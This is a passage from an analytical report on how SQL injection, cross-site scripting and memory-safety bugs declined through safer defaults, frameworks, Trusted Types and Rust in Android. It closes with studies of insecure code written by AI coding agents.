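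Damage is a third measure. CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have used, known as KEV. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2026) applies the Top 25's scoring method to 182 flaws from that catalogue, with very different results:

| Flaw class | Rank in the Top 25 | Exploited flaws in the Top 25 data | Rank among exploited flaws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XSS | 1 | 7 | 10 |
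| SQL injection | 2 | 4 | Outside the top 10 |
| Cross-site request forgery | 3 | 0 | Outside the top 10 |
| Operating-system command injection | 9 | 20 | 1 |
| Missing authentication | 21 | 11 | 4 |

MITRE suggests that the gap exists because scanners find some flaws easily, attackers prefer flaws that let them run code, and some attacks are hard to detect. Even the ranking of exploited flaws is a crude measure of damage, because it doesn't account for how many victims each flaw had.

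SQL injection is therefore probably much rarer per website than in 2010, though none of these sources has consistent data over time to show by how much. The evidence for a decline in XSS is weaker. XSS is still common across the web, and the clearest declines are inside organisations that changed how their developers write pages.

### Filtering the input

The first widespread response was to clean up the data visitors sent. PHP, the language behind much of the early web, had a feature called magic quotes that put a backslash before every quotation mark in incoming data. It was on by default for years, so it protected many developers who had never heard of SQL injection.

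It worked badly because the right way to escape text depends on where it will be used, which often isn't settled when the text arrives. A backslash doesn't make text safe in a web page, and O'Brien's name could end up on the screen as O\'Brien. Developers who saw this removed the backslashes, sometimes just before using the name in a query. PHP dropped the feature in 2012.

Filters between the visitor and the program had a similar weakness. Web application firewalls block requests that resemble known attacks, and Internet Explorer 8 added a comparable filter for XSS in 2009. Wang, Bangert and Kern write in *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* that such filters stop only known categories of attack and have subtle security problems of their own. Chrome removed its XSS filter in 2019.

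### Queries that developers no longer write

Parameterised queries existed before SQL injection was publicly known. Java's standard database interface had them in February 1997, nearly two years before Forristal's article. Speed was one attraction, because a database can prepare a query once and run it many times with different values.

PHP developers had to wait longer. The language's original interface to MySQL, the database most of them used, did not support query parameters. PHP added interfaces that supported them in 2004 and 2005, but the old one stayed in the language until December 2015. Thousands of tutorials used it, so for much of this period, a beginner who copied a typical example got vulnerable code.

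*Secure by Design at Google* (Kern, 2024) argues that even where query parameters are available, it isn't enough to tell developers to use them and have reviewers look for mistakes. Every query in the program has to be safe for every possible input. If one developer forgets to use parameters and one reviewer misses the mistake, the program is no longer safe. The team also has to check again with each release.

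Web frameworks made forgetting less likely by writing most queries themselves. Ruby on Rails appeared in 2004 and Django, a Python framework, in 2005. With Django, the balance lookup from the start of this report could look like this:

```
customer = Customer.objects.get(user_name=name)
balance = customer.account_balance
```

The framework builds the SQL query and sends input such as a name as a parameter, so the developer has no SQL to paste the name into. Developers adopted these frameworks mostly because they saved work, and the protection was included.

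A small MCP server that offers database access often has no web framework around it, so its author writes SQL directly and faces much the same choice as a web developer in 1998. This may help explain why SQL injection was the most common confirmed flaw in TrendAI's sweep of MCP servers.

### Templates that escape by default

Most websites build their pages from templates, which are files of markup with gaps for the changing text. In Django's early versions, a developer had to ask for escaping at each gap. From version 1.0, in September 2008, Django escaped everything unless the developer asked it not to:

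```
<p>{{ comment }}</p>         escaped
<p>{{ comment|safe }}</p>    inserted unchanged
```

Rails made the same change in August 2010. React, a popular library for building pages in the browser, escaped text by default when Facebook released it in 2013.

The change also made mistakes easier to notice. Before it, a page looked normal in testing even if a developer had forgotten to escape a comment and left the page open to attack. Now, a developer who forgets to mark trusted markup as safe sees stray tags such as `<b>` on the screen and quickly fixes the mistake.

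Simple templates escape text the same way everywhere, which isn't enough for links, because a web address can itself contain a script. More advanced template systems detect where on the page each piece of text will be inserted and treat it accordingly. Google uses such systems internally, and the standard library of its Go language includes one.

### Pages assembled in the browser

Server templates became less important as websites moved more of their work into the browser. JavaScript on a search page, for example, might read the search term from the page's address and write it into the page. If the code does this with the `innerHTML` property, the browser interprets the term as markup and can run a script hidden in it. The term never passes through the server's template, so the template can't escape it. This is called DOM-based XSS, after the document object model, the browser's internal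 representation of a page.

A content security policy lets a site specify which scripts the browser may run on its pages. The policy makes many XSS flaws harder to exploit but leaves them in the code, and Wang and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes bypass it.

Trusted Types, which Chrome added in May 2020, works more like Kern's `TrustedSqlString`. Once a site turns it on, `innerHTML` and similar APIs no longer accept ordinary strings, only special values that the site's code must create through a short function called a policy. A security reviewer can then focus on the policies and ignore most of the other code.

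*Eliminating XSS by adopting Trusted Types* (Guðmundsson, 2021), a talk by a Google security engineer, estimates from the company's bug reports that Trusted Types, a browser feature, would prevent at least 61% of DOM-based XSS. But each site has to turn it on, and an older site may need a lot of rewriting first. Safari added support only in 2025, and Firefox in 2026. Trusted Types therefore can't explain much of any earlier decline outside Google and a few other companies.

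### What Google measured

Google had begun enforcing similar rules before a program reached the browser. From early 2018, its compilers rejected JavaScript that used any of the dangerous functions directly. Developers had to use replacements that accept only values of six safe types, and the functions that create those values check or escape the text.

Wang and colleagues counted the DOM-based XSS flaws reported in one large product:

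| Period | Flaws reported |
| --- | --- |
| Year before adoption | 10 |
| Year during adoption | 2 |
| Year after adoption | 1 |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. If each of the 11 flaws from the first and last years had been equally likely to appear in either year, the probability of one or none in the last year would be about 0.6%. But this was a single product, and its team was among the first to adopt the rules. If the team volunteered after an unusually bad year, the number of flaws would probably have fallen somewhat even without the rules. The developers also spent about a year cleaning up old code, which may have removed flaws in other ways.

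The company-wide data come from Google's bug bounty programme. After early 2018, DOM-based XSS made up a shrinking share of the high-priority reports from outside researchers. The share could have fallen because researchers reported more flaws of other kinds, or because of other protections Google introduced in the same period. Wang and colleagues therefore also looked at where the remaining flaws were, and found a growing proportion in old code exempt from the rules, even though the amount of such code was falling. This pattern is easier to explain by the rules keeping flaws out of new code than by researchers losing interest in XSS.

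Google says that it used to find tens of XSS flaws a year in each large application, such as Gmail, and that by 2024 it found only a few across all the applications built on its main frameworks. The later count leaves out a lot of other Google software. PortSwigger, a web security company, reports that Google applied Trusted Types to more than 130 services in two years.

All these figures come from Google, which has a reason to present its methods favourably. The bounty reports are still fairly good evidence, because outsiders earned money for every flaw they found.

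The rules created little extra work for expert reviewers. Google's developers submitted about 10,000 changes to JavaScript files a week, and in the first months of wide adoption, fewer than eight a week on average needed an expert to consider an exemption. Wang and colleagues say any single project can use the same tools, but a company without Google's shared build system and mandatory review would find the rules harder to enforce.

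### Whether pressure came first

David C's account puts pressure before the remedy, since "a decade of compromises and data leaks" led to better defaults. The dates support this better for XSS than for SQL injection:

| Date | Better tools | Outside pressure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1997 | Java has parameterised queries | |
| 2000 | | CERT warns about XSS |
| 2004–2005 | Rails and Django appear; PHP gets parameters | Card companies issue a joint security standard |
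| 2008 | Django escapes by default | Card rules require code review or a firewall |
| 2009 | | Heartland discloses its breach |
| 2010 | Rails escapes by default | |
| 2020 | Chrome supports Trusted Types | |
| 2023–2024 | | MOVEit attacks; US alerts on both flaws |

The parameterised query was invented without a breach to prompt it, but escaping by default came eight to ten years after CERT's warning, when developers had seen many XSS flaws. Even then, the people who added it to Django and Rails were mostly open-source contributors, whom no customer or regulator could punish. They had watched other developers repeatedly make the same mistake and could prevent it by changing their own software. This fits the argument about unsafe defaults better than the economic one.

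The payment-card rules show that outside pressure doesn't always lead businesses to fix the underlying code. In December 2004, Visa, Mastercard and other card companies published a common standard for businesses that handle card data. It required them to follow secure coding guidelines that covered both SQL injection and XSS. From June 2008, businesses also had to either have their web applications reviewed for common flaws or put a web application firewall in front of them. The firewall was often easier, but it left the vulnerable query in place.

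Passing an assessment did not guarantee that a company was secure either. Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for American shops, had passed one before it discovered that attackers had got in through an SQL injection flaw. US prosecutors said the attackers stole 130 million card numbers. Such a loss must have frightened other companies into checking their websites, and the rules helped security staff argue for a budget. It is much harder to say how many of them rewrote their queries as a result.

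In May 2023, a criminal group began stealing data through an SQL injection flaw in MOVEit, a Progress Software product that organisations use to exchange large files. More than 2,000 organisations were eventually affected. CISA and the FBI responded on 25 March 2024 with an alert that asked software executives to have their code reviewed for SQL injection and recommended parameterised queries. A second alert, on 17 September, covered XSS and recommended frameworks that make output escaping easy, but neither alert carried a penalty.

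There is little sign so far that the alerts worked. Zorz (2026), in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*, writes that too many vendors have moved too slowly despite years of urging. CISA's review found that 41.5% of the entries in its catalogue of exploited flaws were of types that had been on MITRE's list nearly every year since 2019. CISA blames the persistence of these flaws on the culture of software companies rather than on technical difficulty. However, the review covers fiscal years 2024 and 2025, when companies had little time to act on the alerts, and the 41.5% includes memory-safety bugs and other flaws besides SQL injection and cross-site scripting.

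The effects of pressure and better defaults are hardest to separate at Google. According to Guðmundsson's talk, XSS accounted for more than a third of the company's bug bounty payments in 2018, so Google could see how much its own mistakes were costing it. It also controlled the tools its developers used, so it could change the defaults. Few companies have had both that incentive and that control.

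Pressure probably did more to spread the safe tools than to create them, and it was not the only reason they spread, since many developers adopted Django or Rails to work faster. WordPress plugin authors have had the same warnings as everyone else for more than twenty years, but WordPress does not escape their output by default, and they still produce many XSS flaws.

### Old code, gaps and escape hatches

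A new default protects new code first. TalkTalk, a British telephone and internet company, lost the personal data of almost 157,000 customers in October 2015 through SQL injection in old web pages. It had acquired the pages when it bought another company's business in 2009, and didn't know they were still online. No framework or training course could have helped with those pages until somebody found them. Google had a team looking for its old code, but at the end of 2020 it still exempted less than 1% of its more than a million files from at least one of the new checks.

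Safe interfaces also have gaps. Drupal, free software for running websites, has a database interface meant to prevent SQL injection. On 20 May 2026, Drupal (2026) announced an SQL injection flaw in the interface itself. Visitors could exploit it without logging in, but only on sites that used the PostgreSQL database. Security Boulevard (2026) explains that the names of values in a request, as well as the values themselves, could influence the conditions in a query. LangGraph's developers made nearly the same mistake with filter keys, and Drupal had another flaw involving such names in 2014.

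Attackers were using the new flaw within days, according to The Hacker News' *Drupal Core SQL Injection Bug Actively Exploited, Added to CISA KEV* (2026). When thousands of sites depend on one interface, a mistake in it exposes many of them at once, but one update can also repair them all.

Every safe interface has an escape hatch for jobs it can't do. Django lets developers mark text as safe or write raw SQL. React's equivalent is `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`, a name that is hard to overlook in a review. In Trusted Types, the escape hatch is a policy, which can contain a mistake or rely on a faulty cleaning function, according to Michał Bentkowski, a security researcher quoted by PortSwigger.

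How much harm these exemptions do depends on who can use them. In a response to the US standards agency NIST, Google says its exempt code is rare and clearly labelled, and an expert must review it before anyone can submit it. In most other organisations, a developer under pressure can add `|safe` to a template without asking anybody.

### A default that browsers changed

In cross-site request forgery, a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site, such as a bank. The browser used to attach the bank's cookies automatically, so the request looked as if the customer had made it. The established defence is to put a secret value in each form and reject requests that don't include it. Rails and Django began to do this automatically, and OWASP dropped the flaw from its 2017 Top 10 list after finding it in only about 5% of applications.

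In 2020, Chrome also changed its default so that it leaves a site's cookies out of most requests that come from other sites, unless the site asks for something else. This protected sites whose owners had never heard of the flaw. It also broke some logins and embedded payment pages until their developers changed a setting, and Google paused the change for a few months early in the pandemic. Some other browsers haven't adopted this default, and it has exceptions, so sites still need the secret value.

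The flaw is nevertheless third on MITRE's 2025 list, with 1,750 reports and no known exploitation. MITRE warns that these attacks are hard to detect, so some may have been missed. But researchers can report a missing secret value as a flaw even when most visitors' browsers would block the attack, so the number of reports could keep rising while the danger falls.

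## What reduced memory-safety bugs

In November 1988, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program that spread to several thousand computers on the early internet, partly through a buffer overflow in a common network service. Microsoft's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019) reported that about 70% of the flaws the company assigned CVE numbers each year were still memory-safety bugs.

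Memory-safe languages are almost as old as programming, but most of them rely on a garbage collector, which finds memory the program no longer needs and frees it. This takes processor time and can pause the program at a bad moment, which is often unacceptable in an operating system's core or a phone's modem. *Beyond Single-Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) attributes the long dominance of C to its performance and control. Rust, the most widely adopted of the newer languages meant to replace C, only reached version 1.0 in 2015.

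For most of those years, people who wrote systems software could limit the damage from memory-safety bugs but had no practical way to rule them out. People who now build agents that read untrusted text are in much the same position.

### Making the bugs harder to exploit

The first response was a series of exploit mitigations, which leave the bug in the program but make it harder for an attacker to use.

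A stack canary is a secret value that the compiler puts between a function's data and the address where the program will resume when the function returns. An overflow that reaches the address normally overwrites the canary too, so the program checks the canary before it uses the address and stops if the value has changed. StackGuard did this in 1998, and Microsoft added a similar option to its C++ compiler a few years later. A canary doesn't protect data elsewhere in memory or guard against use-after-free bugs.

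Non-executable memory stops the processor from running data as code. Attackers responded by reusing short pieces of code already in the program, a technique called return-oriented programming. Address randomisation makes this harder by loading the program at a different place each time. But if another bug reveals one address, the attacker can often work out the rest, so attackers began to combine several bugs in one attack.

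Memory tagging is newer and needs processor support. It gives each small block of memory a tag and stores a matching tag in each pointer to the block. The tag changes when the program frees the block, so if the program later uses an old pointer, the tags usually don't match and the program stops. Arm's version has sixteen possible tags, so an old pointer has roughly a one in sixteen chance of still matching.

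Slides by Miller (2020), a Microsoft security engineer, include yearly counts of the memory bugs the company patched:

| Type of bug | 2006 | 2010 | 2014 | 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stack corruption | 31 | 25 | 3 | 11 |
| Heap corruption | 37 | 63 | 27 | 130 |
| Use-after-free | 10 | 44 | 184 | 98 |

The heap is the memory a program uses for data that has to outlast a single function. Stack bugs, which canaries guard against, became much less common, while the other two types increased. Some of this change reflects where researchers looked, since they have little reason to hunt for bugs that attackers can no longer use.

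Mitigations made customers safer. Miller reports that mass attacks through flaws in Microsoft's systems software had become uncommon by 2020. Attackers who exploited a new flaw most likely did so in a targeted attack before a patch existed, and many attackers had switched to tricking people into giving up their passwords. But mitigations also add overhead to every product that uses them, usually by slowing it down or using more memory, and Google (2024) gives this recurring overhead as one reason they weren't a lasting solution.

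### Microsoft after the worms

In 2001 two worms, Code Red and Nimda, spread through Microsoft's web server, IIS. Code Red used a buffer overflow, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing*. Michael Howard, who worked on Windows security at the time, recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that the worms led some customers to reconsider using IIS. Although much of the damage from a worm falls on other people, Microsoft itself stood to lose these customers.

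On 15 January 2002, Bill Gates sent all Microsoft employees a memo on "Trustworthy Computing". Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* says that Code Red, Nimda and similar attacks led him to write it. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) reproduces the memo, in which Gates told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with adding features. He gave a commercial reason, writing that without trustworthy products, people would be unwilling or unable to use the rest of Microsoft's work, including its new .NET platform.

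Microsoft then stopped development on Windows to look for security flaws. The stoppage involved more than 8,500 engineers, took nearly two months and cost at least $100 million, according to *Gates says Microsoft security push cost $100 mln* (Abreu, Reuters, 2002). *What security push?*, a post on Purdue University's CERIAS blog, reports one employee's claim that responding to a major flaw often cost the company close to $1 million. If that was right, the stoppage would have paid for itself by preventing about a hundred major flaws, even without counting lost customers.

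Worms continued to spread in 2003, Slammer through SQL Server in January and Blaster through a Windows networking component in August. Both used buffer overflows for which Microsoft had already published patches. The flaw that Blaster used was also in Windows Server 2003, one of the products the engineers had reviewed during the stoppage.

Windows XP Service Pack 2, released in August 2004, relied less on finding every bug. It turned on the firewall by default, which kept many worms from reaching vulnerable services. It also encouraged people to turn on automatic updates, added canaries to more of the system, and added support for non-executable memory. Lipner and Howard write in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (2005) that the service pack's changes blocked a significant number of the flaws outsiders had reported in earlier versions of Windows.

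This is the clearest case of a software vendor changing its priorities because of damage to others, and it depended on three unusual conditions: the worms disrupted businesses around the world, everyone knew whose software they had attacked, and customers could switch to another web server. The maker of an agent framework is much less likely to face all three.

### What improved and what did not

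Microsoft issued 40 critical or important security bulletins for Windows 2000 Server in its first 320 days on sale, but only 9 for Windows Server 2003 over the same period. The new version of IIS had one bulletin in two years, for a component that was off by default. Lipner and Howard call these results encouraging but warn that the samples were small. Some of the improvement also came from safer default settings, which the final security review had changed significantly.

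Memory bugs stayed at about 70% of Microsoft's CVEs from 2006 to 2019, according to Miller's figures. Microsoft wrote in 2019 that the problem was getting worse as it wrote more code and used more open-source software, which suggests that the share was not steady merely because memory bugs and other flaws were falling at the same rate.

Ignorance can't explain Microsoft's memory-safety bugs, because the company required its engineers to take security training every year and made code-scanning tools part of their normal work. Miller's slides even include a memory bug he introduced into the core of Windows in 2016, despite being one of the company's leading experts on such bugs.

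Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019) describes a bug in the Edge browser. The code correctly checked a position in a piece of text, but a later line could change the text's length and make the position invalid before the program used it. Moving the check closer to where the program used the position fixed the bug, but another developer could bring it back by rearranging the code. C++ has a type called `span` that can enforce such checks, but developers have to choose to use it.

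Microsoft changed its incentives and what its engineers knew, and its customers became safer. But its developers kept writing memory bugs because the language still allowed them.

### How Rust rejects the mistake

This short Rust program contains a use-after-free:

```
let first = &names[0];
names.clear();
println!("{}", first);
```

The first line keeps a reference to the first name in a list. The second line empties the list and frees the names, and the third tries to print the freed name. In C++, similar code would compile and might appear to work in a test. Rust's compiler rejects the Rust version because the second line changes the list while `first` still refers to part of it.

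Rust prevents overflows by checking each access to a list while the program runs, which slows the program slightly. It checks references during compilation, which adds no running time. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) says that the two checks together eliminate the vast majority of memory-safety violations.

Rust's `unsafe` blocks allow operations that the compiler can't check for memory safety, which developers may need to control hardware or call a C library. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in such blocks.

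### What happened in Android

Around 2019, the Android team began writing more of its new code in memory-safe languages. Google says it made the change because memory bugs were becoming more expensive and complex to deal with. At first the team used Java and Kotlin, which suit apps and higher-level services. In 2021, Android added support for Rust for low-level components that would otherwise have been written in C++.

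Google's posts give these figures for memory bugs among Android's reported vulnerabilities:

| Year | Memory-safety bugs | Share of all vulnerabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 35% |
| 2023 | Slightly more than in 2022 | Lower than in 2022 |
| 2024 | 36 (projected in September) | 24% |
| 2025 | | Below 20% |

The 2022 count is from Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022), and the 2025 share is from Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025). LWN's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13 (Google security blog)* notes that 2022 was the first year memory bugs were not the majority.

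Google acknowledged in 2022 that correlation doesn't prove the change in languages caused the decline in Android's memory-safety bugs. The company had also added a memory allocator that makes bugs harder to exploit and expanded its fuzzing of old code. But other projects used similar tools without a similar shift, and Android's decline closely followed the change in languages. All the data come from Google, which has promoted Rust heavily, though the vulnerability counts are based on public security bulletins.

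Vander Stoep also compares languages directly. In 2025, Android had about 5 million lines of Rust with one known memory-safety bug, which developers fixed before release. That is 0.2 bugs per million lines, compared with about 1,000 historically for Android's C and C++. The ratio is 5,000 to 1, so Google's claim of a more than 1,000-fold reduction would still hold if a few more Rust bugs were found. People have had longer to find bugs in the C and C++ code, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair but could hardly explain a gap this large.

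Unsafe blocks don't seem to undo Rust's benefit. At 4% of Android's Rust code, they would contain about 200,000 lines, which would have about 200 memory bugs if they were as faulty as Android's C and C++ code.

The one known bug was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, an image library. Android's hardened allocator had put inaccessible memory after the buffer, so the overflow caused a visible crash and could not be exploited. Mitigations are therefore still useful in a largely safe codebase.

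The safety of a memory-safe language also depends on the unsafe code beneath it. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) describes several bugs that Microsoft researchers found in Rust's standard library. Ordinary safe code could trigger some of them. As with Drupal's database interface, the mistakes were in code meant to keep other programs safe.

### Why the total falls while the old code stays

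The number of memory-safety bugs in Android fell because developers kept finding and fixing old bugs while adding few new ones. They did this without rewriting most of the old C and C++ code.

Suppose a product contains 1,000 undiscovered memory bugs. Each year its developers find and fix 30% of those present at the start of the year, and new code adds another 300. The total stays at 1,000 indefinitely. Now suppose the team switches to a safe language for nearly all new code, so that only 10 new bugs appear each year:

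| Year after the switch | Bugs at the start | Found and fixed | Added | Bugs at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 300 | 10 | 710 |
| 2 | 710 | 213 | 10 | 507 |
| 3 | 507 | 152 | 10 | 365 |
| 4 | 365 | 109 | 10 | 265 |
| 5 | 265 | 80 | 10 | 196 |

After five years the product has about 80% fewer bugs, although nobody has replaced any of the old code. If developers fix a fraction *f* of the bugs each year and add *a* new ones, the total approaches *a*/*f*. That limit is 1,000 when *a* is 300 and about 33 when *a* is 10. If the team used the safe language for only half its new code, *a* would be 150 and the total would settle at 500.

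Google's simulation assumes that bugs last 2.5 years on average. If bugs disappear at a constant rate, the share still present after *t* years is *e* to the power of −*t*/2.5. For five-year-old code this is about 0.135, so new code has about 7.4 times as many bugs per line. With the longer lifetimes from a 2022 study of open-source projects, Google gets a factor of 3.4. Most of the bugs are in new code, so rewriting the oldest code first would usually be a poor use of developers' time.

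The argument fails where nobody is looking for the old bugs, because *f* is then close to zero. Average lifetimes can also hide a few dangerous bugs in old code. Phone modems still run a lot of old C and C++, and GCVE's *CVE-2026-0164* (2026) records a missing bounds check in Google's modem software that could let an attacker run code without any action by the user. Ars Technica's *Google shoehorned Rust into Pixel 10 modem to make legacy code safer* (2026) reports that Google added a Rust component to the Pixel 10's modem without rewriting the rest. According to BGR's *Your Google Pixel 10 Just Got A Major Security Upgrade* (2026), the component reads responses from the domain name system (DNS). That is a sensible place to start because those responses come from outside the phone.

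The number of bugs fixed in a year also differs from the number that remain. If the team in the example found 60% of its bugs in the second year, it would fix 426 bugs, twice as many as in the table, and have only 294 left. *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities* and *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) describe a large jump in patched vulnerabilities from one month to the next. Such a jump could mean that Android had become less safe or that people had become better at finding old bugs.

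### The cost of changing languages

The usual objection to memory-safe languages is that rewriting a large, mature program is too expensive. For this reason, *CHERI under Fault Injection* calls Rust an incomplete short-term solution for old systems. Android avoided most of the cost by leaving old code in place, but it still had to train developers and make Rust work smoothly with C++. A smaller company might find that harder to afford.

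Rust seems to have saved Android's developers time once they had learned it. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than similar C++ changes, and that developers undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Many of the same developers worked in both languages, which makes the comparison fairer, though they may have chosen Rust for tasks that suited it. If the savings are real, a vendor has a reason to switch to Rust even when it pays for none of the damage from a breach.

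Rewriting C code in Rust is also becoming easier. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Google replaced giflib, a C library for reading GIF images, with a Rust version that was no slower, although people still had to supervise the translation. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) tested translated programs on known flaws. The memory bugs were gone or ended in a controlled failure, but two flaws remained that let an attacker crash the program.

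### Other flaws and new products

Memory-safe languages don't prevent most other flaws. Google's counts and percentages work out to about 70 Android vulnerabilities of other kinds in 2019, about 160 in 2022 and about 115 in 2024. The increase since 2019 offset part of the fall in memory bugs, but the other vulnerabilities were usually less dangerous. In 2022, memory bugs made up 36% of Android's vulnerabilities but 86% of its critical ones.

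Most agent products are written in Python or JavaScript, which are memory-safe languages. Developers probably chose them for convenience and got protection from memory bugs as a side effect. The use-after-free that Check Point found was an exception, and presumably came from a component in C or C++. But *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) points out that Python still allows code injection, for instance through pickle. A Python program can also contain SQL injection or path traversal as easily as a C program can.

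This contrast supports the argument about unsafe defaults. The same developers, with the same incentives and training, rarely write the old bugs that their language prevents but often write the ones it allows. The evidence is limited because the researchers who studied agent products were mostly looking for other flaws and may have missed some memory bugs.

An agent vendor could do what Android did and stop adding one class of flaw to new code without rewriting the rest. It would have an easier start than Android, because most agent products are new code with few old bugs to wait out. For the same reason, vendors can't blame their flaws on decisions from the 1990s. In the example above, a new product that adds 300 bugs a year and fixes 30% of those present at the start of each year has 300 after one year, 510 after two and 657 after three. The longer its developers wait to change how they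 write new code, the closer it gets to the older product's 1,000 bugs.

The right change depends on the flaw. For SQL injection, it could be something like Kern's `TrustedSqlString`. For path traversal, it could be a file interface that can't open anything outside one folder. Go's standard library has had one since 2025, but Python's built-in `open` accepts any path. Many MCP servers no longer have maintainers, so their flaws won't get fixed.

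## Whether AI-written code and AI bug-finding change the pattern

An AI agent could find the flaws in an abandoned MCP server and write a patch for very little money, but it could also write several new servers with the same flaws in an afternoon. In the last section's example, a product that gains *a* bugs a year and has a fraction *f* of its existing bugs fixed each year settles at *a*/*f* bugs. If AI doubles *a* from 300 to 600 and *f* from 30% to 60%, the total stays at 1,000. The backlog shrinks only if *f* grows by a larger factor than *a*, and finding more bugs doesn't raise *f* unless people fix them. So coding models may produce old flaws faster than people can review them, even while AI makes finding and fixing flaws much cheaper.

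The four explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | AI-written code | AI bug-finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak incentives | Vendors use the time they save to launch sooner | Companies fix flaws that could cost them customers, while flaws in free software wait |
| Unsafe defaults | Models repeat unsafe calls from the code and examples around them | Developers fix one flaw and the same interface produces another |
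| Gaps in knowledge | Models trained on decades of security advice make fewer old mistakes than people | Reports show developers what they missed, and they stop repeating it |
| No fix for prompt injection | Better code limits the damage but leaves the weakness | Scanners find more ways in that nobody can fully close |

### Code that passes its tests

Tests usually check whether a program does its job, and an insecure program can still do its job. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, September 2026) looked for working but insecure code in the output of coding agents. The researchers gave seven agent frameworks 150 Python tasks. In some tasks the agents had to write a secure version of insecure code, and in others they were given a real flaw and its type and had to repair it. The agents produced 1,030 usable results.

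The researchers first checked that each result was valid Python and passed the available functional tests. They then ran a security scanner and a second program that scored risky patterns, such as outside input near a function that runs commands. This left 252 results that passed the functional tests but looked insecure. The researchers read all 252 and confirmed 170:

| What went wrong | Results | Share |
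| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent kept an insecure call | 42 | 24.7% |
| The agent added a new flaw | 41 | 24.1% |
| The agent wrote a weak defence | 36 | 21.2% |
| The agent left out a necessary defence | 22 | 12.9% |
| Other | 29 | 17.1% |

In one task, an agent had to repair a command injection flaw. It added a length check and renamed some variables but still passed the input to the shell. The tests passed because they used only harmless input. In another task, the agent tried to prevent path traversal by comparing strings instead of working out where the path led.

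Some frameworks had a second agent review the first one's work, but it rarely flagged the flaw in the confirmed cases. This is partly because the 170 confirmed cases exclude any flaw that the reviewer caught and the first agent then fixed.

The confirmed failure rate of 16.5% of all results is a poor estimate of how often coding agents write insecure code today. Every framework ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The researchers also chose later tasks partly to explore patterns they had already seen, and they didn't read results that passed both security checks.

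In seven of the eight failures involving unsafe deserialization and five of the six involving command injection, the agent left out a protection, usually by keeping the dangerous function. Safe replacements for these functions are well documented. The agents tended to edit around what the existing code did, which fits the argument about unsafe defaults.

### What newer agents leave out

Tests of more recent agents found somewhat different mistakes. In March 2026 DryRun Security, which sells code review software, had three agents build a family allergy tracker and a racing game. The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.2, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* reports that 26 of the 30 pull requests, or batches of changes, had at least one vulnerability. DryRun counted 143 issues, but probably counted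 some flaws twice because it scanned each pull request and then the finished programs.

The most widespread problem was missing or faulty access control. All three agents wrote a login check for ordinary requests to the game but didn't apply it to WebSocket connections, a separate channel for live updates. They also wrote code to limit repeated requests but never connected it to the application. The problems Help Net Security describes don't include SQL injection or XSS, perhaps because the agents used libraries that prevent both by default.

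DryRun used its own product to determine what counted as an issue, and no human team built the same programs for comparison. The prompts also contained no security guidance. Even so, Codex finished the allergy tracker with eight issues, one fewer than the starting code had.

Vaughan (2026), in *The Security Decisions AI Agents Make*, describes another test without security instructions, using Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4. In all 12 sessions, the agents hashed passwords with a suitable function, whereas the students in Naiakshina's study protected passwords only when the researchers told them to. But the agents accepted one-character passwords and never limited repeated requests. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that models can fill some gaps in a developer's knowledge while leaving out other protections that nobody requested.

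Explicitly asking for secure code might help coding agents as it helped those students, but none of these studies gave the same agent the same task with and without that request. Bai's repair tasks show only that an explicit request isn't always enough, at least for an older model.

*Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Kahn and Hastings, July 2026) reports that every script tested had exploitable vulnerabilities. Kahn and Hastings asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini for three office automation scripts each, then asked Claude Code to list up to five vulnerabilities in each of the nine scripts. It listed exactly five per script, 45 in total, so the count mostly reflects the limit. Claude Code might have found more without the limit, or it might have padded its lists to reach five.

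Code written by Claude Code had 17 distinct types of problem, nine of which appeared in code from all three products. Similar training could explain the overlap, but so could a reviewer that looks for the same things every time. No person checked the findings independently. Some are doubtful, such as SSRF in a script whose purpose is to fetch any web address its user enters. A user who runs that script on their own computer gains no access they didn't already have.

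### Why 42.6% doesn't show that AI code is worse

In TrendAI's sweep of MCP servers, Oliveira and Fiser found signs of AI-written code in 29 of the 68 repositories with confirmed exploitable flaws (42.6%). The signs they looked for included emoji, decorative boxes and unusually large amounts of error handling. They estimate that AI helped write at least 20% of all the repositories, so the vulnerable ones look more likely to contain AI-written code.

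To test this, one needs to know how many of the sound repositories would show signs of AI under the same rule. The 20% is a deliberately low estimate based on several signs, and the researchers don't specify which combination gave 42.6%. The rates for single signs vary widely. About 19% of all the repositories had emoji in their source code, 36% had more than one emoji in any file, and 50% had unused imports. The conclusion changes with the rate:

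| Sound repositories with signs of AI | Chance of a flaw with signs of AI, compared with no signs |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | About 3 times as high |
| 36% | About 1.3 times as high |
| 42.6% | The same |
| 50% | About a quarter lower |

In GitHub's contributor records, by contrast, an AI bot had contributed to 8.3% of all the repositories but only 3% of the exploitable ones. That 3% is only two repositories, though, and developers often submit AI-written code under their own names.

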